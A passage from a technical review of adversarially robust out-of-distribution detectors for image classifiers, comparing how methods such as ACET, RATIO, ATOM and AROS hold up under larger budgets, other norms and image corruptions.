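On SVHN, GOOD-100 separated the classes almost perfectly without an attack, so its smaller losses can't be due to an uninformative score. ACET was ahead of it on CIFAR-100 photographs at the training budget and slightly behind at twice that budget. GOOD-100 had the higher adversarial AUROC in three of the main comparison's twelve dataset pairs at the training budget and in nine at the larger one. Those nine include the four CIFAR-10 pairs, and in three of these GOOD-100 was within four points of chance.

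The conclusion also depends on which version of GOOD is compared with ACET. GOOD-80, the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10, was ahead of ACET in only five of the twelve pairs at the larger budget and behind in six. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, it was ahead on CIFAR-100 and noise but behind on SVHN (33.1% against 49.1%) and classrooms. The loss was also not the only difference in training. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, GOOD started from a trained network and continued for 900 epochs, while ACET had 100. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that training on the bound for every outlier makes the score less sensitive to the exact budget. This training reduces the detector's usefulness only slightly on MNIST and SVHN but removes most of it on CIFAR-10.

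How well robustness transfers also depends on the OOD inputs. The same ACET network for house numbers lost 9 points on CIFAR-100 photographs and 38 on uniform noise. Its training outliers were photographs, so its extra margin may exist mainly around photographs. A single figure for robustness at twice the budget would hide this difference.

### When high confidence may not be an error

With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn an OOD input into a real example of a known class. The detector should accept the result, but these tests count every altered OOD input that scores like a known class as a mistake. Suppose a photograph of a chimpanzee and one of a dog typically differ by 0.25 per colour value. At CIFAR-10's resolution, their L2 distance is then about 14, so an attacker with that budget can replace the chimpanzee with the dog. No detector that recognizes dogs can therefore stay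 robust at every budget, and its AUROC should fall once the budget is large enough.

Augustin and colleagues tested how large a perturbation must be before robustness fails, using detectors trained with an L2 budget of 1.0 around outliers. They searched balls of increasing radius around Tiny Images pictures for the most confident prediction and plotted the average maximum confidence against the radius. For ACET and RATIO, this average became high only at relatively large radii, whereas it was already high at small radii for an ordinary network, outlier exposure and adversarial training on in-distribution images alone.

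Augustin and colleagues also examined the altered images, for budgets from 0.5 to 3. Attacks on the ordinary network added only fine-grained noise, while attacks on RATIO had to add features resembling the target class, such as pointed ears for a cat, wheels for a car or antlers for a deer. When the attack started from misclassified test images, such features were visible from a radius of about 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They therefore questioned whether to enforce L2 robustness beyond 1.0. They define an altered image as adversarial only if it shows no meaningful features of another class, so images with these added features may not count.

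This complicates the CIFAR-10 results for ACET and GOOD. An L-infinity budget of 0.01 keeps the L2 change well below 1.0, but a budget of 0.03 allows an L2 change of up to 1.66. Some of the altered CIFAR-100 images that fooled ACET at the larger budget may therefore have contained real features of a CIFAR-10 class. Such features are harder to create under an L-infinity limit, because the attacker can't concentrate the change on a small area, such as an animal's ears. The L2 size at which they appear could therefore differ between L-infinity and L2 attacks.

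This may also help explain why robustness lasted longer on SVHN. Turning a photograph of a landscape into a house number takes a larger perturbation than turning a chimpanzee into something like a dog. Augustin and colleagues found OOD images on which even an L2 budget of 3 was too small to produce a proper digit, and on those images the confidence of ACET and RATIO stayed low. It therefore makes sense to require robustness of a house-number detector at budgets where it might be unreasonable to require it of a CIFAR-10 detector.

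High confidence at large radii is not always justified by the content of the perturbed image. In some of the failures that Augustin and colleagues show, RATIO's confidence in a CIFAR-10 class rose to 100% even though no recognizable feature had appeared. In others, its confidence was already too high on the unaltered image.

Researchers disagree about where the limit lies. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that CIFAR-10 images don't change perceptibly at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and that earlier work with budgets as small as 1/255 was too lenient. At 8/255, the L2 change can be well above the 1.0 that Augustin and colleagues had in mind. Both groups base their views on looking at example images, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered to fool one network. Neither group had people label the altered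 images. With such labels, a tester could leave out the images that now show a known class and see how much of the loss at large budgets remains.

### Training with a larger budget

The obvious remedy is to train at the largest budget an attacker might use. Chen and colleagues varied the budget for ALOE, which adversarially trains on both in-distribution images and outliers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German traffic signs. The attack altered both in-distribution and OOD images, and the figures are averages over six OOD test sets.

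| Budget | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10, AUROC | ALOE, CIFAR-10, AUROC | ALOE, CIFAR-10, false positive rate at 95% | ALOE, traffic signs, AUROC | ALOE, traffic signs, false positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 25.1% | 91.3% | 54.0% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| 2/255 | 6.0% | 83.3% | 75.9% | 95.9% | 4.0% |
| 3/255 | 1.5% | 73.5% | 83.1% | 91.2% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 1.5% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 16.1% |

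Training and attack appear to use the same budget in each row, so each row would then describe a different ALOE network. The slight rise on CIFAR-10 between 3/255 and 4/255 is consistent with this, although an attack that failed at the larger budget would produce the same pattern. Outlier exposure, which doesn't depend on a training budget, shows no such rise.

If so, the table shows that robustness declines as the budget grows even when the training and attack budgets match, but it doesn't measure transfer. On traffic signs the decline is modest. On CIFAR-10 the detector wrongly accepts more than half of the OOD inputs at the smallest budget and more than four fifths at the largest. To judge whether a larger training budget helps, one would also need to attack the network trained at 1/255 with a budget of 4/255, and to measure how much the larger training budget worsens performance on unaltered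 images. The ablation reports neither result. Its attack also used only ten steps at every budget, so true robustness may be lower than reported.

Augustin and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, though for networks whose adversarial training used only in-distribution images. They trained one network with an L2 budget of 0.25 and another with 0.5, then tested both on OOD inputs attacked with a budget of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the larger training budget raised the average adversarial AUROC from 42.0% to 57.4%, but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 92.7% to 88.9% and the classification accuracy from 94.0% to 90.8%. The trade-off was worse on SVHN, where the AUROC rose by 3 points under attack and fell by 6 on unaltered images. Training with a larger budget can therefore improve robustness to attacks well beyond that budget, but with worse performance on unaltered images.

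For RATIO, which also trains on attacked outliers, the same doubling of the in-distribution budget made almost no difference. The average adversarial AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 84.3% with the smaller budget and 83.6% with the larger one. Both versions used an outlier budget of 1.0, the same as the attack's. The outlier budget probably matters more than the in-distribution budget when the attack alters only OOD inputs, but Augustin and colleagues did not vary the outlier budget.

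Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained several existing defences at a still larger budget, 8/255. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of them did worse than chance when an attack at the same budget altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. ALOE, with the highest class probability as its detection score, had an AUROC of 84.3% without an attack and 28.7% with one. Even against an attack at 4/255, half its training budget, it reached only 37.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured 75.5% at that budget. The larger training budget may account for part of the gap, but the outliers (photographs of food instead of Tiny Images) and test sets also differed. Whatever the cause, a nominal training budget of 8/255 did not ensure robustness at 4/255.

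Training is harder with a larger perturbation ball. PGD has to search further and more often misses the maximum, and the training loss pushes the network harder to lower its confidence everywhere. When Augustin and colleagues trained a large network using ACET with an outlier budget of 1.0, its confidence on CIFAR-10 test images repeatedly ended near 10%, so they had to switch to a smaller network. On CIFAR-100, they couldn't obtain a robust ACET network at all. Adding adversarial training on in-distribution images, as RATIO does, made training stable. GOOD collapses in a similar way when its worst-case term is introduced too quickly. In both methods, predicting a uniform distribution for every input minimizes the outlier term at any budget.

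### Detectors designed for 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues responded to these failures with ATD, a detector built for the larger budget. It extracts features with a robust classifier and trains a second network, the discriminator, to separate in-distribution features from outlier features. The outliers are partly real images, which the training attacks, and partly artificial features from a generator that tries to fool the discriminator. The CIFAR-10 results show how the AUROC changes as the attack approaches the training budget:

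| Images attacked | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs only | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% |
| In-distribution images and OOD inputs | 94.3% | 88.3% | 69.3% |

Under the two-sided attack, ATD loses 6 points over the first half of the budget and 19 over the second. It is therefore losing robustness quickly when the attack reaches the largest perturbation used in training, and there is little reason to expect the loss to slow under larger ones. A combination of four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, lowered the two-sided result at 8/255 only slightly, to 68.8%.

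That check matters because the main attack in this comparison, PGD from a single starting point, can be far too weak. ATOM still had an AUROC of 72.8% on CIFAR-100 when this attack perturbed only the OOD inputs at 8/255. The more varied search by Meinke and colleagues had already broken ATOM with less than a third of that budget. A reader who ignored the difference in attacks would conclude from these results that ATOM becomes more robust as the budget grows.

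More recent work has added few measurements of how much robustness a detector loses beyond its training budget. In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with other detectors over a range of budgets around 8/255 and reported that its advantage held against attackers of different strengths. A detector can stay ahead of others while losing most of its robustness, so that advantage doesn't measure how much HALO loses at larger budgets. AROS, another newer detector, has a published test at 16/255, twice the usual budget.

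Results at that budget would be especially informative for HALO because it uses a term from a method for training robust classifiers to avoid excessive margins. For a training image $x$, the method finds an adversarial change $\delta$ within the training budget and requires the prediction to stay the same at $x+\delta$. At $x+2\delta$, the network must predict the class that an ordinary, non-robust network assigns to $x+\delta$. If $\delta$ changes the ordinary network's prediction from "dog" to "cat", the robust network is trained to predict "dog" at $x+\delta$ and "cat" at $x+2\delta$. ATD uses a classifier trained in this way to extract its features. Both detectors therefore rely on training that discourages constant predictions under changes of up to 16/255, and good results at 8/255 may partly depend on giving up robustness at 16/255.

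## Does training against one norm protect against another?

Some protection against other norms comes free, because one perturbation ball can contain another. The L2 ball of radius 1.0 that RATIO uses around outliers, for example, contains the L-infinity ball of radius 4.6/255, which is 1.0 divided by √3,072. The table gives the largest balls that fit inside three typical training balls for CIFAR-10 images:

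| Training ball | Largest L-infinity ball inside | Largest L2 ball inside | Largest L1 ball inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| L2, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

L2 training protects against L-infinity attacks better than the reverse. Training against L2 perturbations of up to 1.0 also covers L-infinity perturbations up to more than half the usual budget of 8/255. Training against L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 covers only very small L2 perturbations, because an L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into a single colour value.

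The L2 and L-infinity balls overlap, but each also contains changes that fall outside the other. For instance, an L2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change 16 colour values by 0.25 each, about eight times the usual L-infinity limit. Robustness to such changes depends on the network.

### What transfer depends on

The simplest case is a detection score that is a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights $w_i$. With a budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker can raise this score by at most

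$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\;(\text{L-infinity}), \qquad \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \;\;(\text{L2}), \qquad \epsilon\max_i |w_i| \;\;(\text{L1}).$$

Suppose an L-infinity attack at 8/255 raises the score of some OOD input exactly to the threshold. The L2 and L1 budgets that do the same damage depend on how many colour values the score uses. If it gives equal weight to each value it uses, they are:

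| Colour values used | Equivalent L2 budget | Equivalent L1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 96 |

Three detectors with the same L-infinity robustness can thus differ more than fifty-fold in L2 robustness. L-infinity training also favours concentrated weights, which make transfer worse. It penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and among weight vectors of equal L2 length, that sum is smallest when only one weight is nonzero. L1 training penalizes the largest weight, so it favours scores that use the whole image. Real detectors aren't linear, but for small changes the gradient acts like the weights, so transfer should be better when the gradient is spread over many colour values.

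### An early result that held in one direction

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues found in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that transfer between sparse and dense changes can be very uneven. They gave an MNIST classifier an eleventh class for outliers and trained it on digits that an attack had altered, so their outliers were adversarial examples of known classes, not unfamiliar objects.

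The experiments used two attacks. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes every pixel by the same magnitude in one step, which is an L-infinity change. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map approach) repeatedly picks the most influential pixel and changes it strongly. It altered an average of about 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. An altered digit counted as an error if the classifier neither flagged it nor recognized it correctly.

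Grosse and colleagues' classifier trained on JSMA misclassified 20.8% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.1 but only 0.3% at 0.6. Their classifier trained on FGSM misclassified 90.4% of JSMA images but almost no FGSM images. Large FGSM changes were the easiest to catch because the classifier's task is to detect the perturbation. An OOD detector's output should not be affected by the perturbation, so the asymmetry may not carry over to OOD detection. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that later optimization-based attacks defeat their approach.

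### RATIO under an L-infinity attack

Augustin and colleagues trained RATIO with L2 perturbations only, then tested how well it classified images from known classes under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including Square Attack. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still classified correctly. The numbers in the network names are the L2 training budgets for in-distribution images.

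| Network | L2 attack, 0.5 | L2 attack, 1.0 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 52.7% | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| Adversarial training without outliers, 0.25 | 65.0% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| RATIO-0.25 | 70.5% | 34.2% | 29.2% |
| Adversarial training without outliers, 0.5 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 30.6% |
| RATIO-0.5 | 73.3% | 44.1% | 37.7% |

Training on attacked outliers helped most under the unseen norm, L-infinity. For networks trained with a budget of 0.5, it added 3 points under the L2 attack at that budget and 7 under the L-infinity attack. For networks trained with a budget of 0.25, it added 5 points under the L2 attack at 0.5 and 15 under the L-infinity attack. ACET did not attack in-distribution images during training, but it still kept some accuracy where outlier exposure had none.

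Augustin and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the larger number of attacked images, since both terms of the objective reward constant behaviour inside an L2 ball. The outlier budget of 1.0 may also have helped, because an L2 ball of that radius covers more of the L-infinity ball than one of radius 0.25 or 0.5. The gain nearly vanished on SVHN, where RATIO-0.5 reached 28.2% and its counterpart without outliers reached 27.6%. They think this is probably because Tiny Images doesn't reflect the specific structure of house numbers.

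None of this measures detection. Augustin and colleagues computed the worst-case AUROC only under L2 attacks, so their results don't show whether RATIO still rejects OOD inputs under an L-infinity attack. Comparing RATIO with ALOE would be informative because the two methods differ only in the norm, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested only ALOE of the two, because it uses the L-infinity norm, as they do.

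### How AROS stabilizes its embeddings

AROS applies part of its defence to the embedding, the list of numbers a network computes just before its final layer, instead of the image. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) designed it to pull a disturbed embedding back towards where it would have been without the attack. The pull doesn't depend on which pixel norm the attacker used, which gives some reason to hope that the defence transfers between norms.

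AROS first trains an ordinary classifier using only in-distribution images, perturbed by ten-step PGD in the L-infinity norm. It then discards the final layer and keeps the rest as an encoder.

To create artificial outlier embeddings, AROS fits a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class and draws random points from it. By default, it keeps only points that are less likely than about 99.9% of the training embeddings. These points lie around the edges of the known classes. If AROS keeps points from the less likely half instead, its adversarial AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 drops from 80.1% to 53.0%.

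Both kinds of embedding then pass through a neural ODE, a layer that treats its input as the starting point of a motion:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z), \qquad z(0) = \text{the embedding}.$$

The network $h$ determines the direction and speed at every point, and the output is the position at time 5. A point where $h(z)=0$ is an equilibrium, because a motion that starts there stays there. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if motions that start close enough to it remain nearby and converge to it. A sufficient condition is that all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives $a_{ij} = \partial h_i/\partial z_j$ at the equilibrium have negative real parts. This holds if every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

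The training loss encourages these properties:

$$\text{CE} + \gamma_1\|h(z)\|_2 + \gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_i a_{ii}\Big) + \gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\big(-|a_{ii}| + \sum_{j\ne i}|a_{ij}|\big)\Big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy for telling real embeddings from artificial outliers. The second term puts the embeddings near equilibria, the third makes the diagonal entries negative, and the last makes them dominate their rows. The published formula has a minus sign in the third term that would reward positive diagonal entries, which contradicts the accompanying explanation and is probably a misprint. The weight $\gamma_1$ is 1, and the other two are 0.05.

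A final layer with two perpendicular weight vectors keeps the equilibria of the two groups apart, and the probability it assigns to the outlier group is the detection score.

A one-dimensional example shows that dynamics with stable equilibria can erase a small disturbance within one region but magnify one that crosses a boundary. The system $\dot z = h(z) = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Suppose −1 stands for outliers and 1 for known classes. Starts at 0.8 and 0.6 both end at 1.00, so an attack that shifts the embedding from 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't change the end point. A shift from −0.1 to 0.1 is just as large but moves the end point from −1.00 to 1.00.

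The pixel norm therefore still matters, because the encoder was trained to resist L-infinity changes. AROS can withstand an L2 attack only if the embedding stays on the correct side of the boundary. The penalties also encourage stability but don't guarantee it, because they sum over all rows of the matrix, and the total can be low even if one row is bad.

### AROS under attacks absent from its training

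Mirzaei and Mathis first compared AROS with other detectors under an L-infinity attack. PGD altered both in-distribution and OOD images by up to 8/255, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against three OOD test sets, of which LSUN contains photographs of scenes:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 1.6% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| ALOE | 16.1% | 26.6% | 50.7% |
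| ATD | 37.1% | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| RODEO | 37.8% | 38.2% | 85.1% |
| AROS | 80.1% | 86.4% | 82.4% |

AROS was then tested under other attacks. For the L2 norm and the larger L-infinity budget, the reported results cover only AROS, so readers can't tell from these tests whether it transfers better than its competitors.

| Attack on AROS | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 93.0% | 90.6% |
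| AutoAttack, L-infinity, 8/255 | 78.9% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, L-infinity, 8/255 | 76.4% | 82.9% | 78.6% |
| PGD, L2, 128/255 | 81.6% | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| PGD, L-infinity, 16/255 | 70.3% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

The L2 attack was slightly less damaging than the original L-infinity attack, including when the in-distribution data was CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In all nine comparisons, the AUROC was 0.4 to 1.5 points higher under L2, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs.

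This is evidence of transfer, but the L2 budget was small. Changing 256 colour values by more than 8/255 each would exceed the L2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.50), so the attack could exceed the L-infinity limit on at most 255 of the 3,072 values. On ImageNet the budgets were 64/255 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity. Their ratio is the same, so the attack could again exceed the L-infinity limit on at most 255 values, out of roughly 150,000 at the usual image size. An L2 budget of 1.0, which Augustin and colleagues used for detection, would have tested transfer to L2 more severely.

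AROS lost another 8 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 16/255. It is unclear whether this is two or four times the training budget, because the published algorithm gives a training budget of 4/255 for small images and 8/255 for large ones, while the tests use the reverse.

Mirzaei and Mathis also tried three transfer attacks, which use another model to construct the altered image and then show it to the detector. The first row of the table repeats the direct attack results for comparison. DHM is a detector without adversarial training, and the OOD inputs are from CIFAR-100.

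| Attack | AROS | RODEO | DHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct PGD, 8/255 | 80.1% | 37.8% | 1.8% |
| DTA, 16/255 | 84.7% | 61.6% | 72.9% |
| DeCoWA, 16/255 | 83.8% | 57.8% | 60.1% |
| SASD-WS, 16/255 | 82.3% | 49.5% | 64.6% |

AROS did best in all four rows, but DHM's results show how much weaker the transfer attacks are than a direct attack. DHM's AUROC is 100% without an attack and 1.8% under the direct one. The transferred images, at twice the budget, lower it only to between 60% and 73%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, DHM beat AROS under DTA on all three test sets. A good result against these attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a detector performs when an attacker has access to it.

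### Whether the robustness of AROS is real

The size of AROS's lead calls for caution. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 35% for ATD on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, also with images from both datasets attacked at 8/255. Mirzaei and Mathis measured 37%, so the two evaluations roughly agree on ATD. HALO, the best detector in the first evaluation, reached 49%. AROS, which trains on no outlier images, reached 80% in the second, or 74% with a smaller network of the type that HALO uses.

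One experiment on AROS's components is hard to reconcile with real robustness. Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained encoder with an ordinary one and still measured an AUROC of 56.7% under the attack at 8/255. An ordinary classifier that used its highest class probability as the score had an AUROC of 0.0% under the same attack. Small changes to an image can move an ordinary encoder's embeddings a long way. Once an attack has moved an OOD embedding into the region of the known classes, stable dynamics should keep it there, and moving a legitimate image out of its region should be easier still. The above-chance AUROC therefore suggests that the attack failed to find such changes.

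The design of AROS could cause such failures. In the example with $z - z^3$, a small shift near an equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 by time 5, and so does the gradient that PGD uses. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so shrinking alone doesn't weaken the attack, but numerical error in the ODE solver can exceed values this small. *Adversarial robustness of stabilized neural ODE might be from obfuscated gradients*, cited in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025), raises the same concern about this type of network. "Obfuscated gradients" is another name for gradient masking.

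Some of the results are evidence against gradient masking. AUROC was only 1 to 3 points lower under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, than under PGD. Direct attacks also did more damage than transferred ones. But a random search has little to guide it when the score is flat, and transferred attacks did far less damage than the direct one even on DHM, which has no defence.

A better test would bypass the ODE. The attacker would use the encoder's gradient to alter an image of a chimpanzee, for example, until its embedding matched that of a real dog, then pass the altered image through the whole detector. If the two embeddings match, the rest of AROS can't tell the images apart. No one has yet reported such a test in both norms, so the L2 figures for AROS show only that one kind of attack failed, and transfer between norms is only one possible explanation.

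### Training on several norms at once

ACET, ALOE, RATIO, ATOM, ATD, HALO and AROS each train with one norm at a time. Extending adversarial outlier training to several norms takes one more maximization:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_j\;\max_{\|z-x'\|_j\le\epsilon_j} H(u,p(z))\Big],$$

where $j$ runs over the chosen norms, each with its own budget. PGD searches every ball and the network trains on the worst image found. A variant averages the losses instead. With three norms, the search costs about three times as much.

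Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied ordinary classifiers in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). They proved that, in a simple statistical model, robustness to one norm must conflict with robustness to another. In their experiments, classifiers trained on several norms were less robust to each than classifiers trained on that norm alone. In 2022, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein found a method that needs less computation. They took a classifier already robust to one norm and trained it against only L1 and L-infinity attacks. After three passes through CIFAR-10, it had some robustness to the other norms.

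The linear score explains why two norms can protect against a third. The sum of the squared weights is never more than the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. If neither an L1 attack with budget $\epsilon_1$ nor an L-infinity attack with budget $\epsilon_\infty$ can raise the score by more than some amount $m$, then

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(\epsilon_1\max_i|w_i|\big)\big(\epsilon_\infty\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)} \;\le\; m,$$

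so an L2 attack with budget $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ can't do so either. For budgets of 12 and 8/255 this L2 budget is 0.61, almost three times what the L1 ball contains. This is transfer beyond containment, though the proof holds only for linear scores.

The same geometry applies to detectors, but adding norms may affect their performance differently. A classifier has to keep different classes apart inside all the balls. The outlier term only rewards uniform predictions, and being uniform in the L1 ball doesn't conflict with being uniform in the L-infinity ball. Uniform predictions on outliers conflict instead with confidence on the known classes. Extra norms might therefore reduce performance only slightly when the outliers are house numbers and the classes are animals, and more when the outliers resemble the classes.

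The training terms for in-distribution images and outliers could also use different norms. Augustin and colleagues mention that RATIO allows a different threat model for each, but they used L2 for both in their experiments. Anyone training with different norms would have to check for masking, since PGD can miss the maximum in each additional ball.

ROSS, a 2026 detector by Stoica and colleagues, isn't trained against any norm. It makes 25 copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and combines the median of their scores with a measure of how much the scores vary. An attack shifts the centre of the noise distribution, and the overlap between the original and shifted distributions depends only on the L2 length of the shift. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can move the centre by 17 standard deviations, but an L2 change of 0.5 can move it by only 5, so ROSS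 should resist the L2 attack more easily. The main tests don't check this because they use only L-infinity attacks, at different budgets. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the best version fell from about 81% at 2/255 to 59% at 8/255, whether the attack targeted in-distribution or OOD images.

### L1, patch and spatial attacks

The main robustness tests of RATIO, HALO, ROSS and AROS use L-infinity or L2 changes. Norm-ball containment offers little protection against anything else. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker switch twelve colour values from 0 to 1, a change with an L2 length of about 3.5. An 8-by-8-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 192 colour values and can reach an L2 length of 13.9. Even shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by 1.0 each if the image contains a vertical edge between black and white, which gives an L2 length of 9.8. All three changes are far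 outside the balls on which the detectors trained.

Two tests of AROS resemble these attacks but don't measure robustness to them. DeCoWA warps images while searching for a perturbation, but the final change must stay within 16/255 per colour value. Mirzaei and Mathis also tested whether AROS flags images containing hidden triggers, which make a sabotaged classifier choose a wrong class. On BadNets triggers, which are small visible patches, AROS scored 80.3 on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 79.2 of STRIP, a method designed to detect triggers. On CIFAR-100, AROS scored only 67.5 against STRIP's 86.0. These patches were meant to fool the classifier, and a patch designed to fool AROS itself would be a harder test.

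## Does robustness extend to image corruptions and combined attacks?

Adding 0.1 to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image brightens it only slightly, but the change is more than three times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 and has an L2 norm of 5.5. Protection against image corruptions therefore depends on how a detector behaves outside the perturbation budget it trained with. Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this for ATOM, which they released in 2020 and published in 2021. They report that ATOM can "generalize to unseen adversarial attacks", meaning corruptions. On CIFAR-10 it resists corruptions better than its competitors, but this seems due more to its choice of outliers than to adversarial training.

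### How ATOM chooses its outliers

ATOM gives the classifier an extra output for outliers, so a network for $K$ known classes has $K+1$ outputs. The detector rejects an image if the probability of class $K+1$ reaches a threshold. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S}\Big[\max_{\|z-x'\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(z)\Big],$$

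with $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=8/255$. Here $S$ is a selected set of outliers, which changes with every pass through the data.

The selection matters because most outliers soon become too easy. An outlier that already has an outlier probability of 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one at 20% adds 1.61. When Chen and colleagues trained on random outliers, most of the pool soon had probabilities near 100%. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ATOM therefore repeats these steps for every pass:

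1. Draw 400,000 random images from Tiny Images.
2. Compute the current network's outlier probability for each unaltered image, and sort the images from the lowest probability (hardest) to the highest (easiest).
3. Skip the hardest fraction $q$ of the images.
4. Train on the next 100,000.

During training, PGD perturbs half of each outlier batch in five steps of size 2/255. The other half stays unchanged so that the detector also works on ordinary OOD inputs.

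ATOM skips some of the hardest images because the pictures of CIFAR classes that remain in Tiny Images tend to look the most in-distribution. For CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.125, so ATOM discards the 50,000 hardest images and trains on those ranked 50,001 to 150,000. For CIFAR-100, $q$ is 0.5, and for SVHN it is 0 because house numbers hardly overlap with Tiny Images. The accompanying theorem covers only L-infinity changes, so the evidence for robustness to corruptions is purely experimental.

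### Four test conditions

Chen and colleagues tested each detector on unaltered OOD inputs and on three altered versions. The L-infinity attack was 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The corruption attack tried the 75 corrupted copies of each image, described earlier, and kept the one with the lowest outlier probability. The combined attack ran PGD on that copy. ATOM's training used no corruptions, only random crops and horizontal flips.

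The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD test sets. The third and fourth rows each show ATOM with one component removed.

| Detector | Unaltered | Corruption | L-infinity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 96.9% |
| ATOM, random outliers | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 65.2% |
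| ATOM, no adversarial training | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |

The corruption figures are much higher than a detector's likely error rate in ordinary fog, because an image counts as an error if the detector accepts even one of its 75 copies. If a detector accepted each copy independently with a probability of 5%, it would fail on 98% of the images. In practice, its decisions on copies of the same image are far from independent, but the test is still severe.

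The test also leaves in-distribution images clean, so a detector that rejected every foggy or blurred image would score perfectly, even though it would be useless on a foggy road. A low false positive rate therefore shows only that corruption rarely makes the detector mistake an OOD input for an in-distribution one.

### Where the resistance to corruption comes from

Under corruption, selecting outliers without adversarial training lowers the false positive rate to 30.6%, compared with 42.3% for adversarial training on random outliers. Combining the two methods lowers the rate by 17 points relative to adversarial training alone and by 5 points relative to selection alone.

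The ablation doesn't include a version with neither selection nor adversarial training, but two other detectors give a rough idea of how it would perform. Outlier exposure accepts 56.3% of the corrupted inputs, and SOFL, an earlier method with several extra outputs for outliers, accepts 62.1%. Compared with either detector, selection alone helps more than adversarial training alone.

Even the 5-point difference may be partly chance, since Chen and colleagues trained and tested each detector only once. ATOM's rate under corruption varied between 24% and 29%, also a 5-point range, when the weight $\lambda$ was changed from 0.1 to 5. Replacing DenseNet with WideResNet had a larger effect, lowering ACET's rate from 66.9% to 35.8% and ATOM's from 25.3% to 13.2%.

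A comparison of ACET with outlier exposure also suggests that adversarial training has no consistent effect on robustness to corruptions. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on each of three in-distribution datasets in the standard setup, with WideResNet, and with a different outlier collection. ACET accepted fewer corrupted inputs in six of the nine comparisons, though in two of these the difference was below half a point and both detectors failed almost completely. It accepted more in the other three, and ATOM beat both methods in all nine.

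One possible explanation is that hard outliers draw the boundary of the accepted region closer to the known classes. An ordinary OOD input would then have to change more before the detector accepted it, whatever the kind of change. Adversarial training also adds a margin, but only against the changes that PGD finds within the L-infinity ball, and blurring changes an image in a different direction. Someone concerned only with corruptions could therefore select hard outliers and skip adversarial training, which is the slower part. On one GPU, Chen and colleagues needed about 5 hours to train outlier exposure, 17 for ACET and 21 for ATOM.

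### How many hard outliers to skip

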